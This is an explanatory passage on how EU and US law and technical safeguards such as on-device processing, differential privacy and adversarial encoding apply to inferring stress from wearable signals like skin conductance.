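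Even then, the employer has to show that the monitoring is necessary and that no less intrusive method would work. It also can't reuse the readings to judge performance. The Commission warns that continuous monitoring with wearables may itself increase stress at work.

The guidelines don't discuss a worker who wears her own watch to the office. They do cover a language-learning app that uses emotion recognition, which a student may use on her own but a school may not require. By analogy, a watch that an employee chose for herself and whose results only she sees probably isn't banned. That conclusion wouldn't hold if her employer required the watch or collected its stress scores.

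Companies that break the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. No authority appears to have announced such a fine for emotion recognition yet, so the Commission's examples remain the main guide to what the ban means.

### High-risk status for smartwatches

Outside work and education, emotion recognition is generally legal in the EU, but the AI Act classifies it as high-risk. Its providers must manage risks, check the quality of their data, keep technical documentation and design for human oversight, among other duties.

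The European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 give the example of a smartwatch that uses signals such as voice and heart rate to monitor whether its wearer is sad, curious, happy or bored, and then suggests ways to feel better. The Commission considers the watch high-risk even if only the wearer sees the results. That goes further than many privacy arguments, which mainly concern readings that reach someone else. In *Brussels Orders Algorithms*, heise online expected the example to cause discussion in the wearable industry.

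The Act lets providers exempt some listed systems from high-risk status based on their own assessment, but not systems that profile people. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health or behaviour. An individual stress score fits that definition, so the maker of a watch that produces one probably can't use the exemption.

General-purpose assistants are difficult to classify. Under the draft, language-based AI companions aren't high-risk as such but could become so if they are intended to recognise emotions from biometric data, for instance during voice calls. An assistant that receives a user's heart rate and calendar can infer that a meeting upset her, even if its maker never advertised this feature. The maker could argue that reading emotion isn't the assistant's purpose.

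A footnote in the February 2025 guidelines, however, suggests that when a company puts a system on the market, the workplace ban may apply if the technology is merely capable of inferring emotions. If authorities also used that test for high-risk status, it could cover any language model with access to pulse data, because someone can always ask the model how the user feels. A test based only on advertised features would miss most of the inferences a model can make. It would probably be better to consider whether the company has instructed or trained the assistant to respond to emotion in body signals, or tested whether it does. In the experiment with GPT-4 Turbo, instructing the model to use body signals made a large difference.

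### Which dates apply after the Digital Omnibus

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI. The text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, delays the start of the high-risk rules for emotion recognition to 2 December 2027. A major reason was that the technical standards companies were meant to follow weren't ready. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, only one had come out by then. The amendment did not delay the ban on emotion recognition at work and in education.

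Systems already on the market when the high-risk rules start will be covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A stress-detecting watch that goes on sale in November 2027 could therefore stay outside those rules as long as its design remains much the same. Makers of AI assistants would find this harder because they replace their models every few months, though not every new model would necessarily count as a significant design change.

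The Act also requires that people be told when they are exposed to emotion recognition. This duty applies from 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026). The law firm Addleshaw Goddard says people must be told, at the latest, when they first encounter the system. Another law firm, William Fry, notes in *Time running out as AI transparency guidelines published* that the duty applies in addition to any requirements under data protection law.

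This duty may protect wearers less than it seems to. It falls on the "deployer", which the Act defines as whoever uses the system under their own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. A shop that reads its customers' emotions is clearly a deployer. But if a watch computes its owner's stress on the device, the user may be the owner herself, who doesn't have to notify anyone because her use is personal. A company that runs the inference on its own servers looks more like a deployer, though it might dispute that.

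The transition rule creates another doubt, because a literal reading could excuse older high-risk systems from the notice duty. Under the text on EUR-Lex, "this Regulation" applies to those systems only after a significant change, except for the banned practices. A court might well reject the literal reading, since it would be strange for lawmakers to leave the duty in force from August 2026 and, in the same amendment, exempt almost every system it could apply to.

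### When a pulse is health data under the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) regulates the data rather than the system. If the company can link the user's three records to her, all three are personal data. The company then needs a legal basis, such as her consent, for using each one, and must tell her the purpose.

The GDPR gives some categories of data stronger protection, and a company generally needs explicit consent or another specific justification to use them. Emotions aren't one of these categories. Biometric data is, but only when a company uses it to identify someone uniquely. A company that uses EDA to estimate stress isn't using it to identify the wearer, so the stronger protection for biometric data doesn't apply. The same EDA trace can count as biometric data under the AI Act but not under the GDPR.

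Health data is the more promising category. The GDPR defines it as data about someone's physical or mental health that reveals information about their health status, and its preamble includes a person's "physiological or biomedical state", whatever the source of the information. Read broadly, that covers any pulse or EDA recording. European data protection authorities took a narrower view in 2015, in guidance on health apps written under the law that the GDPR replaced. They said that a single pulse reading without other information usually reveals nothing about someone's health, but that readings collected over time and combined with details such as age may do so. This fits the evidence on inference, since long records have revealed pregnancy and medication far better than short ones have revealed moods.

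The authorities also treated data as health data whenever a company drew conclusions about someone's health from it, whether or not the conclusions were right. The Court of Justice took a similar position in *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), a case about data that Facebook's owner collected from other websites and apps. It held that the GDPR's stronger protection applies whether or not the information revealed is correct.

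A score that estimates chronic stress or the risk of an anxiety disorder is clearly health data. The label "stressed" for one tense evening is less certain, because people are often stressed without being unwell. Similarly, a typed message saying "I feel stressed" is very likely health data in a log kept for a therapist, but may not be if it is a passing remark about a deadline. A company that stores months of such labels or remarks would be wise to treat them as health data.

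### What the user can do about an inferred label

In *Nowak* (2017), a case from Ireland, the Court of Justice decided that an examiner's comments on a candidate's exam script were personal data about the candidate. Opinions and assessments can therefore be personal data, and a computer's inference that someone is stressed should be too. The user has a right to a copy of that inference, as well as the signal trace and her own message.

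The user has a weaker right to take the label elsewhere. The GDPR's right to data portability lets people move their data to another service in a usable format, but it covers only data that a person has "provided". The authorities' guidance on this right includes data that a device observes, such as a wearable's heartbeat readings, but excludes what a company infers from it. She could move her messages and EDA trace to a rival assistant, which could then compute its own label.

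She can also ask the company to correct inaccurate data, but it is much harder to prove that she wasn't stressed on a particular evening than to prove her date of birth, since there is usually no measurement to settle it. She could at least ask the company to add her own account to the record. If the company keeps her personal calibration, those numbers are also personal data while they remain linked to her, so her right to have data erased can cover them even after the recordings are gone.

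### Why regulators doubt employees' consent

Consent under the GDPR must be freely given, which is unlikely, according to the preamble, where there is a clear imbalance between the two sides. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, applied this to employers in its 2020 guidelines on consent. It considers consent a problematic basis for most of their data processing, because workers may fear the consequences of refusing.

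The Dutch authority had reached the same conclusion about wearables in 2016, before the GDPR applied. It investigated two companies that had given employees activity trackers and could see how much the employees moved and, at one company, how they slept. The authority treated this as health data and decided that the employees' permission didn't make the processing lawful, because they depended financially on their employer. An employer could still give staff trackers as a gift if it didn't see the results.

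In 2022 Hungary's data protection authority fined Budapest Bank 250 million forints for using AI to analyse customers' emotions in recorded phone calls. The bank hadn't properly told customers about the analysis. That case concerned voices, and there seems to be no comparable decision about EDA.

### The limits of US health privacy law

The United States has no general federal privacy law. Its best-known health privacy law, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), covers health insurers, most healthcare providers and the companies that handle data for them. It doesn't usually cover a company that sells a wristband or an AI assistant directly to consumers.

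HIPAA treats signals, inferences and self-reports alike because its protections depend on who holds the information. Suppose a hospital records a patient's skin conductance, a note that she seemed stressed and her own statement that she was. HIPAA protects all three in the hospital's files, but not in a copy she sends to a consumer assistant.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can still act when a company deceives its customers. In 2023 it required the online counselling company BetterHelp to pay $7.8 million over allegations that it had shared customers' data with Facebook and other companies for advertising after promising to keep it private. The data included self-reports, such as answers to an intake question about whether someone had been in therapy before. The FTC could use the same power against a company that broke a promise about EDA, but a company that promised little would be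 harder to pursue.

### Washington's law and inferred data

Washington State passed the My Health My Data Act in 2023, largely to regulate companies that HIPAA does not cover. The act protects "consumer health data", meaning personal information that identifies someone's past, present or future physical or mental health status. Its examples include bodily functions, vital signs and measurements of them, so the law can cover pulse and very probably EDA.

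The law also covers health information that a company derives from data that isn't about health, by any means, "including algorithms or machine learning". If software guessed from someone's purchases that she was depressed, the guess would be consumer health data even though the purchases were not. With EDA, both the signal and what is inferred from it may be covered. The typed "I feel stressed" is also covered if it identifies the user's mental health status, but as in Europe, it is unclear whether ordinary stress counts.

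A company may collect this data only with consent or as far as necessary to provide a service the consumer has requested. Someone who buys a wristband to count her runs hasn't requested a stress score, so the company would need her consent to compute one from data about her health. The company needs separate consent to share the data and a signed authorisation, which expires after a year, to sell it.

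The law lets consumers sue, which few state privacy laws do. But the first widely reported suit, filed against Amazon in 2025, concerned location data from phone apps, not body signals. The law also excludes people acting as employees, so a worker whose employer tracks her stress can't rely on it.

### Illinois's biometric law

The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 is the country's strictest biometric privacy law in terms of exposure to lawsuits. It requires written consent and lets people sue for $1,000 or more even if they can't show financial loss. But it probably doesn't cover body signals, inferences or self-reports. It protects fingerprints, voiceprints and scans of the retina, iris, hand or face, but not skin conductance or pulse.

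Under Illinois's 2008 biometric privacy law, an employer needs written consent to have staff clock in with a fingerprint, but not to record their skin conductance all day. The law may cover emotion software that scans facial geometry, but it would not cover a wristband used to infer the same emotion. It still reflects lawmakers' main concern in 2008, which was identifiers that people can't replace if they are stolen.

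### Does skin conductance count as neural data?

Several states have recently passed laws on neural data, which is data about nervous system activity. Legislators had brain-reading headsets in mind, but some of the laws' definitions also cover the peripheral nervous system, which connects the brain and spinal cord to the rest of the body. This system includes the sympathetic nerves that control the sweat glands.

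Researchers use EDA to measure the activity of those nerves, but a wristband's electrodes detect only the resulting sweat. On a strict view, the sensor measures an effect of nerve activity, as a camera does when it records someone blushing.

The answer depends on the state:

- **Colorado** added neural data to its privacy law in 2024 and defines it as information from measuring the central or peripheral nervous system. That could include EDA. However, the law protects neural data as part of a wider category of biological data that a company uses or intends to use for identification. A company that only wants to know whether a wearer is stressed may fall outside it.
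- **California** has a similar definition in its 2024 amendment, without Colorado's condition about identification, but excludes information "inferred from nonneural information". A company could argue that sweat is nonneural and that anything it concludes about the nerves is an inference. A wearer could reply that this would leave little of the peripheral nervous system covered.
- **Montana** passed its law in 2025 and excludes the "downstream physical effects" of neural activity, with pupil dilation and breathing rate as examples. Sweating fits that exclusion well.
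- **Connecticut**, whose law took effect in July 2026, covers only the central nervous system, so EDA is outside its definition.

No court appears to have ruled on whether EDA counts in any of these states. The case for including it is strongest in California, where wearers have some protection even if it doesn't count. California's general privacy law treats an inference as personal information if a company uses it to build a profile of someone, and in 2022 the state's attorney general concluded that consumers can ask to see inferences a company has generated internally. Unlike Washington's law, California's also covers employees and job applicants.

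None of the four states' laws treats a typed statement as neural data, even though writing one involves the brain at least as much as sweating does. These laws are designed to protect what people haven't chosen to express.

### The polygraph precedent

American lawmakers dealt with employers' use of skin conductance long before smartwatches. A polygraph, or lie detector, records changes in breathing, cardiovascular activity and skin conductance while an examiner asks questions. By the 1980s, many private companies used it to screen applicants and investigate theft. In 1983, Congress's Office of Technology Assessment reported that very little research showed the test was valid for screening.

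The US Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 forbids most private employers to require, request or suggest that a worker or applicant take a lie detector test. It also forbids them to use the results of one or punish someone for refusing. The Act's definition of a polygraph includes the recording of "electrodermal patterns," a signal that stress-sensing wristbands also measure.

Nobody can waive the law's protections by contract, except in a signed settlement of a pending complaint or lawsuit. Congress evidently thought that a rule requiring consent would fail, because an applicant who needs the job will usually say yes, and an innocent person who says no looks guilty. European regulators see the same problem with consent at work, and the EU's ban on emotion recognition deals with it in a similar way.

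The law doesn't apply to government employers, and it lets some security firms and drug companies test certain applicants. A private employer investigating a specific loss, such as a theft, may also ask an employee to take a test if it reasonably suspects that she was involved. She can stop the test at any time, and the employer can't dismiss her over the result without other evidence.

The Act is a limited precedent for affect-sensing systems because it covers only devices used to give an opinion on whether someone is honest. An employer would probably break it by using a wristband to monitor a cashier's skin conductance while asking about missing money, but probably not by using the same wristband to find out which cashiers were stressed.

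A lawsuit in Massachusetts, which has its own lie detector law, shows how that boundary might move. A job applicant sued the pharmacy chain CVS over a video interview that software had analysed. He alleged that the software tracked facial expressions and assessed applicants' integrity, making it an unlawful lie detector. In 2024 a federal judge refused to dismiss the case. The ruling didn't establish that the software was a lie detector, but it is relevant to companies that market emotion software as a way to judge candidates' character.

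A polygraph examiner accuses people while a wellness programme tries to help them, and that difference matters when comparing polygraphs with wearables. But a worker can't easily check what her manager does with a stress score, and the evidence that the score shows how she feels is no stronger than the evidence for polygraphs that Congress found so unconvincing in the 1980s. The precedent supports a ban on employers seeing individual scores more strongly than a ban on workers having wristbands.

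### UNESCO's recommendation

In November 2025 UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology. Its member states had noticed that if protection covers only brain recordings, companies can still learn about people's mental states from other signals. American laws differ over this same gap. The recommendation therefore extends to non-neural data that can be used to infer mental states, which would include skin conductance or heart rate when software uses them this way.

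This approach avoids the argument about whether sweat counts as nerve activity. But it is broad, because nearly anything can be evidence of someone's state of mind, including what they buy and the words they choose. A law this broad would need limits that the recommendation doesn't have to provide.

UNESCO also warns against using neurotechnology to monitor employees' productivity or build profiles of them, and calls for explicit consent and transparency. The recommendation isn't legally binding, so a wearer can't sue a company for ignoring it, though governments can adopt its ideas in national law.

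### The three records compared

The table shows how each law or recommendation would probably treat the user's three records. The rows for Colorado, Montana and Connecticut cover only their provisions on neural data.

| Law | Raw EDA trace | Inferred "stressed" label | Typed "I feel stressed" |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Outside the emotion rules until an AI system uses it to infer emotion | Inferring it is banned at work and in education, with narrow exceptions, and high-risk elsewhere from December 2027 | Outside the emotion rules, because text isn't biometric data |
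| GDPR | Personal data, and often health data if the record is long | Personal data even if wrong, and health data if it concerns her health | Personal data, and health data if it concerns her health |
| HIPAA | Protected only if a covered healthcare organisation or its contractor holds it | Same | Same |
| Washington's My Health My Data Act | Very probably covered, except at work | Covered if it identifies her mental health status, except at work | Covered on the same condition |
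| Illinois's biometric law | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| California's privacy law | Personal information, and possibly neural data | Personal information if used to build a profile | Personal information |
| Colorado | Possibly covered, but only if used for identification | Probably not covered | Not covered |
| Montana | Probably excluded as a downstream effect | Probably excluded | Not covered |
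| Connecticut | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Employee Polygraph Protection Act | Restricted if an employer uses it to judge honesty | Restricted only if an employer uses it to judge honesty | Not covered |
| UNESCO recommendation (not binding) | Included if it allows inferences about mental states | Included | Unclear |

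## Which safeguards limit what can be inferred?

Many laws let a company infer emotion once the wearer agrees, and regulators may never notice a company that ignores the rules. Engineers can add safeguards that depend less on companies behaving well. But a safeguard that protects the data from a thief may do nothing to stop the company that runs the assistant from inferring emotion.

| What it stops | Typical safeguard | What can still happen |
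|---|---|---|
| Interception by an outsider | Encryption | The provider decrypts the readings and analyses them |
| Access by the provider | Processing on the wearer's own device | An app passes on the emotional label |
| The inference itself | Coarse summaries, or data with one attribute removed | Context or a better classifier recovers some of what is missing |
| Use of the inference | Limits on purpose, storage and sharing | The company breaks its own rules |

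Encryption is the most mature of these safeguards, but it does little for the user who typed "I'm fine", because her assistant's provider is the intended recipient of her data. *PrivyWave* (2025) applies a similar idea to wireless sensors that detect a heartbeat without physical contact. It adds decoy heartbeats that only a device with the right key can tell from the real one. A stranger with a sensor in a café would learn nothing useful, at least while the user sits fairly still, but anyone with the key can still try to work out how stressed she is.

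### Keeping the signal on the device

Ademtew and Goytom (2025), in *Synheart Emotion*, present software that estimates emotion without sending anything to a server. Both work for Synheart AI, the company that makes it. A watch samples the pulse 64 times a second, and the software finds the gaps between heartbeats. It uses two minutes of these gaps to compute five measures, including mean heart rate and RMSSD. A set of 200 decision trees then classifies the result as "baseline", "stress" or "amusement" and gives a confidence score. On an iPhone paired with an Apple Watch, each estimate took an average of 4.5 milliseconds, so the software doesn't need a server for speed.

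The software encrypts what it stores and makes no network connection in normal use, but it gives each label and confidence score to the app that requested them, and that app may well have internet access. Anyone can understand the label "stress", while most people could not interpret the 7,680 samples in two minutes of pulse data. An assistant on a company's server could therefore get the most sensitive part of the data without receiving the pulse data itself.

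Keeping a wearer's feelings from the company requires the response to be generated on the device too. A watch can detect stress and offer a breathing exercise by itself, but a chatbot on a remote server has to receive the emotion label to adapt its replies to it. Small language models like those tested by Soyebo and colleagues could keep the whole conversation on a phone, but they are less capable than the models that companies run on servers.

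Local processing doesn't make the label correct, either. The deployed model was right 74.5% of the time on wrist data from WESAD, with an F1 score of 0.623. Ademtew and Goytom pooled two-minute windows of data from 12 people, with each window overlapping the next by half, and split them at random into training and test sets. The same people, and often the same minute of data, appeared in both sets, so accuracy would probably be lower for a new wearer.

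Federated learning keeps data on the phone during training as well. Each phone trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends back only the adjusted weights, which a server averages. Benouis, Andre and Can (2024), in *Balancing Between Privacy and Utility for Affect Recognition Using Multitask Learning*, warn that someone could still reverse-engineer sensitive information from the weights. Preventing this would not stop the finished model from inferring stress.

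### Sending less detail

A device can also send a summary and keep the full recording to itself. Say a user's skin conductance is usually 4 µS over 16 waking hours, but rises to 6 µS during a one-hour argument. Her average for the day is:

(15 × 4 + 1 × 6) / 16 = 4.125 µS

If her daily average normally varies with a standard deviation of 0.5 µS, nobody could notice a rise of 0.125 µS, so nobody could tell from the summary that she had an argument or when it happened.

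Daily averages would not hide a bad month. Suppose a new manager raised a wearer's skin conductance by 0.5 µS all day for 30 days. If her daily averages vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.5 µS, the random variation in the monthly average would be only 0.5 / √30 ≈ 0.09 µS. The rise would be more than five times that, enough to stand out against a well-established baseline. A hot month could cause a similar rise, but her location and weather records would help show whether heat was responsible. Daily averages are thus a reasonable defence against a partner who wants to know about a particular evening, but they offer poor protection from an insurer interested in the past year. The Apple study that detected pregnancy used hourly records.

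Sampling less often is an even weaker safeguard. Lange, Wenzlitschke and Rahm (2024), in *Generating Synthetic Health Sensor Data for Privacy-Preserving Wearable Stress Detection*, reduced the WESAD wrist signals to one reading a second and found that most of the difference between stress and other states remained. A simple classifier scored an F1 of 0.77 using only skin conductance, but 0.28 using only the pulse signal. That gap makes sense because skin conductance changes over seconds and minutes, whereas a pulse of 75 beats a minute repeats every 0.8 seconds, too fast to capture with one sample a second. *Analysing the Performance of Stress Detection Models on Consumer-Grade Wearable Devices* (2022) also found that stress detection worked about as well with low-resolution electrodermal activity (EDA) as with high-resolution EDA.

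### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn about a single record from the result of an analysis. The analyst adds random noise, calibrated so that one record barely changes the result. Formally, a noisy analysis A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible results:

Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ

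ε is called the privacy budget, and a smaller ε gives more privacy. At ε = 0.1, one record can multiply the probability of a result by at most 1.11. At ε = 1 the factor is 2.72, and at ε = 10 it is about 22,000. δ is a small additional amount by which the probability can rise.

Lange, Wenzlitschke and Rahm used this method to produce artificial stress recordings. They trained a generator on WESAD with noise added during training, trained stress classifiers on its output, and tested them on real people. Their best classifier without noise had an F1 score of 0.930. With noise, the best scores were 0.880 at ε = 10, 0.854 at ε = 1 and 0.842 at ε = 0.1.

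Adding the noise while training a classifier directly on the real recordings worked much worse, with a best score of 0.718 at ε = 1. The same type of classifier scored 0.717 in five other tests with added noise. Identical scores under different amounts of noise suggest that it had stopped using the signals and was giving everyone the same answer.

The guarantee also covers only one 60-second window at a time, because the researchers calculated their noise for datasets that differ in a single window. Each participant contributed about 35 windows. Under the standard rule for groups of records, ε = 1 for a window allows up to ε = 35 for a person, so including her data could change the probability of a given result by a factor of more than a quadrillion. That is a worst case, and the real leakage may be far smaller. But a participant who read "ε = 1" would probably think it covered her whole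 recording.

There is also no agreed value for ε. *Privacy-Preserving ECG Data Analysis with Differential Privacy* (2024) notes that researchers have paid little attention to how to choose it, and that some pick whatever value gives the accuracy they want. *Aim High, Stay Private* (2025) chose ε = 5 as the best balance between privacy and usefulness for an artificial version of college students' mental health data. Benouis and colleagues reported their main results at ε = 15, which allows the probability of a given result to change by a factor of more than three million.

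### Why a protected training set doesn't protect the wearer

Differential privacy in training protects the people whose data built the model, but not the person whose signals the model analyses afterwards. In the WESAD experiment, the researchers left each participant out of training in turn and then classified that person's stress. No training safeguard can protect people more than leaving their data out, yet the classifiers still detected stress in these participants with an average F1 score of 0.84 at the strictest setting.

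Training noise does address one risk, membership inference, in which an attacker works out whether someone's data was in the training set. *Membership Inference Attacks Expose Participation Privacy in ECG Foundation Encoders* (2026) found this risk in models trained on heart recordings, especially with small groups or data from a single institution. If everyone in the dataset had a particular illness, membership alone would reveal a diagnosis. But *Pretrained, Frozen, Still Leaking* (2026) tested brain-recording models and found that their output leaked personal attributes much more strongly than membership.

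Noise can protect the wearer if her phone adds it before sending anything, as in the local differential privacy that Apple and Google have used in some products. For a yes-or-no answer at ε = 1, the phone would report the truth with probability e / (1 + e), or about 73%, and the opposite otherwise. A company could still estimate how many of its 100,000 users were stressed last week, but her assistant would get the wrong answer about her 27% of the time even if the sensor were perfect. If the phone sent a freshly randomised answer every minute through a stressful afternoon, the company could average the noise away, so the limit on ε has to cover all the reports together.

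### Removing one attribute and keeping another

Ideally, a wristband would send data that showed whether its wearer was running but not whether she was upset. Researchers try to achieve this kind of separation with adversarial training. An encoder converts the signal into a short list of numbers, from which one classifier predicts the wanted attribute and another predicts the attribute that should stay hidden. Training adjusts the encoder to make the first classifier more accurate and the second less accurate. An early example, *Protecting Sensory Data against Sensitive Inferences* (2018), transformed phone motion data so that apps could still recognise activities but could infer gender, age, weight and height much less accurately.

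Gomasta, Chhaglani and Shenoy (2026), in *NeuroPriv*, tested the method on brain recordings from 36 people, who either rested or did mental arithmetic. The device would keep the raw recording and send only 17 numbers for each stretch of it. Those numbers revealed gender more reliably than whether the person was doing arithmetic. The researchers then trained an encoder to hide gender, age and identity, and tested the result with new classifiers that were not used in its training. The table gives the best balanced accuracy for each target.

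| What the classifier predicts | Original 17 numbers | After adversarial training | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rest or arithmetic (wanted) | 0.788 | 0.781 | 0.500 |
| Gender | 0.858 | 0.563 | 0.500 |
| Age group | 0.789 | 0.467 | 0.333 |
| Identity | 0.692 | 0.206 | 0.028 |

Performance on the intended task barely fell, and the hidden attributes became much harder to infer, but the new classifiers still identified people about seven times as often as chance would. Simpler defences were less effective. In a separate test, blanking out the eight most revealing numbers cut identification from 0.718 to 0.518 but made age slightly easier to infer.

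Testing with new classifiers matters because an encoder may hide identity only from the classifier it was trained against. *Disentangled Adversarial Transfer Learning for Physiological Biosignals* (2020) used wrist recordings, including EDA, from 20 people. In its best-known result, the adversary's accuracy at identifying people fell from 71% to 7%, close to the 5% expected from guessing, while accuracy at telling four kinds of stress and relaxation apart stayed near 80%. But a second network in the same system still identified people 39% of the time, so much of the identifying information had apparently moved elsewhere in the system.

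Benouis and colleagues trained their model with federated learning and added noise to the layers that recognise identity. On the WESAD dataset, stress accuracy fell from about 96% to 90% and identification accuracy from 92% to 47%. Random guessing among the 15 people would be right about 7% of the time. With electrodermal activity (EDA) alone, identification fell from 86% to 50%. The identification figures measure how well the noisy identity classifier worked, and an attacker who trained a new classifier on the layers shared by both tasks might do better.

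An attacker may also try to undo the changes a safeguard makes to a signal. *REAN* (2026), which presents a method for anonymising electrocardiograms, tested this by running the method's output through several filters and a program trained to restore clean signals. Identification stayed at or near chance, but the strongest restoration methods partly recovered gender and age.

A check that compares average scores can also miss information about stress that remains in the data. For example, an app might send a single score meant to reveal exercise but not stress. Half of the user's calm minutes are at rest and score 1, and half are exercise and score 5, for an average of 3. Three-quarters of her stressed minutes are at rest and score 2, and a quarter are exercise and score 6, which also averages 3. The averages match, so the score seems safe. But anyone who knows whether she was exercising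 can detect stress, because stressed minutes score one point higher than calm minutes of the same activity.

He, Li and colleagues (2026) proved in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that this problem is partly unavoidable. If the wanted and hidden attributes are associated, no method can remove every linear trace of the hidden one, both overall and within each group, while keeping a linear signal of the wanted one. In their test on chest X-rays, a standard erasure method hid whether patients had a chest tube across all patients, but not among those with the same diagnosis. Nobody has run the equivalent test for stress and exercise on a wristband, but the two are probably associated in most people's lives, so the same problem seems likely.

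*The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning* (Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues, 2024) proves that data useful for one task must also reveal something beyond that task's answer, provided that the right answer is never completely certain from the input. The paper gives emotion recognition as an example of such uncertainty. If the data raises the chance of guessing the intended label from 50% to 80%, a factor of 1.6, it also raises an attacker's chance of guessing some other attribute by at least about the same factor, even if the attacker already knows the label. This rules out a promise that the data reveals "activity and nothing else", but the other attribute might be trivial, so hiding stress or identity in particular may still be possible.

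### What technical research on emotion AI overlooks

Most of these projects try to hide people's identities while keeping their emotions readable. That suits a company that wants to study stress, but someone who doesn't mind the company knowing her name and wants to keep her feelings private needs the opposite.

*Technical Solutions to Emotion AI's Privacy Harms* (Chowdhary, Ingber and Andalibi, FAccT 2025) reviewed 62 papers from 2019 to 2024 that proposed technical fixes. Thirty-nine described the input data, such as faces or electrodermal activity (EDA), as sensitive, but only six considered the sensitivity of the emotional inferences. About a third treated privacy as data security, and 13 treated it as an obstacle to collecting enough data. Two papers set out to block emotion inference, one from speech and the other from brief facial expressions, and only one included a study with users.

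Chowdhary and colleagues conclude that purely technical approaches are unlikely to solve emotion AI's privacy problems. A hospital, an employer and a border guard could all run the same encrypted, federated system, but the encryption would not stop the employer from learning a worker's mood against her wishes. The researchers suggest that developers talk to the people their systems will analyse, let them choose which data to provide, and sometimes refuse to build the system.

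The criticism applies to Synheart Emotion, which protects pulse data more thoroughly than the emotion label inferred from it. Engineering still matters, because a rule against giving stress scores to managers is much easier to trust when the scores never leave the employee's watch. The review didn't measure how well any of the techniques worked, so it is better evidence of researchers' priorities than of the limits of their tools.

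### Design rules for an affect-sensing assistant

A company whose assistant responds to body signals should infer emotion only for a purpose it has stated and the user has accepted. With a language model, that means keeping the readings out of the prompt until the purpose calls for them, because the model can interpret a heart rate as a sign of emotion even without a feature built to do so. This restriction also means the assistant will miss some useful patterns. If it sees a user's pulse only when she asks about running, it can't detect that her pulse climbs every Sunday night.

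When what a user says about her feelings conflicts with the sensor reading, the assistant should go by what she says. This means it will sometimes leave a distressed person alone, but with a sensor as imprecise as Google's, an assistant that overruled her would probably be wrong at least half the time.

Readings should also expire within days for most purposes. The assistant can update a running average and standard deviation as each reading arrives and then discard the reading, so short retention still allows some personal calibration, but it makes that calibration harder to improve. Ademtew and Goytom estimate that one to two weeks of a wearer's data, or 20 to 50 labelled samples, can raise the F1 score by 8% to 15%. Short retention would also prevent a user from checking whether last spring was worse than this one, unless she had chosen to save her own record.

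Advertisers and employers should receive neither the readings nor anything derived from them, including a sentence about the wearer's stress in a chat summary. Storing this data separately, with keys that the advertising system doesn't have, backs the restriction with a technical barrier. The company holding the data gives up revenue and may charge users more. An employer loses a possible early warning that a team is overworked, though it could ask the team about its workload.

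An off switch for emotion sensing has to stop the inference, not just hide the result. It has to withhold the heart rate from a chatbot as well as the stress score, and delete the calibration and stored estimates. An outside tester can check part of this by switching the feature off and watching what the phone still sends. Seizure alerts and exercise tracking need their own switches, which makes the settings more complicated. Users may miss a prompt to take a break on a day when it would have helped, and if they turn emotion sensing back on, they have to start again without a baseline.
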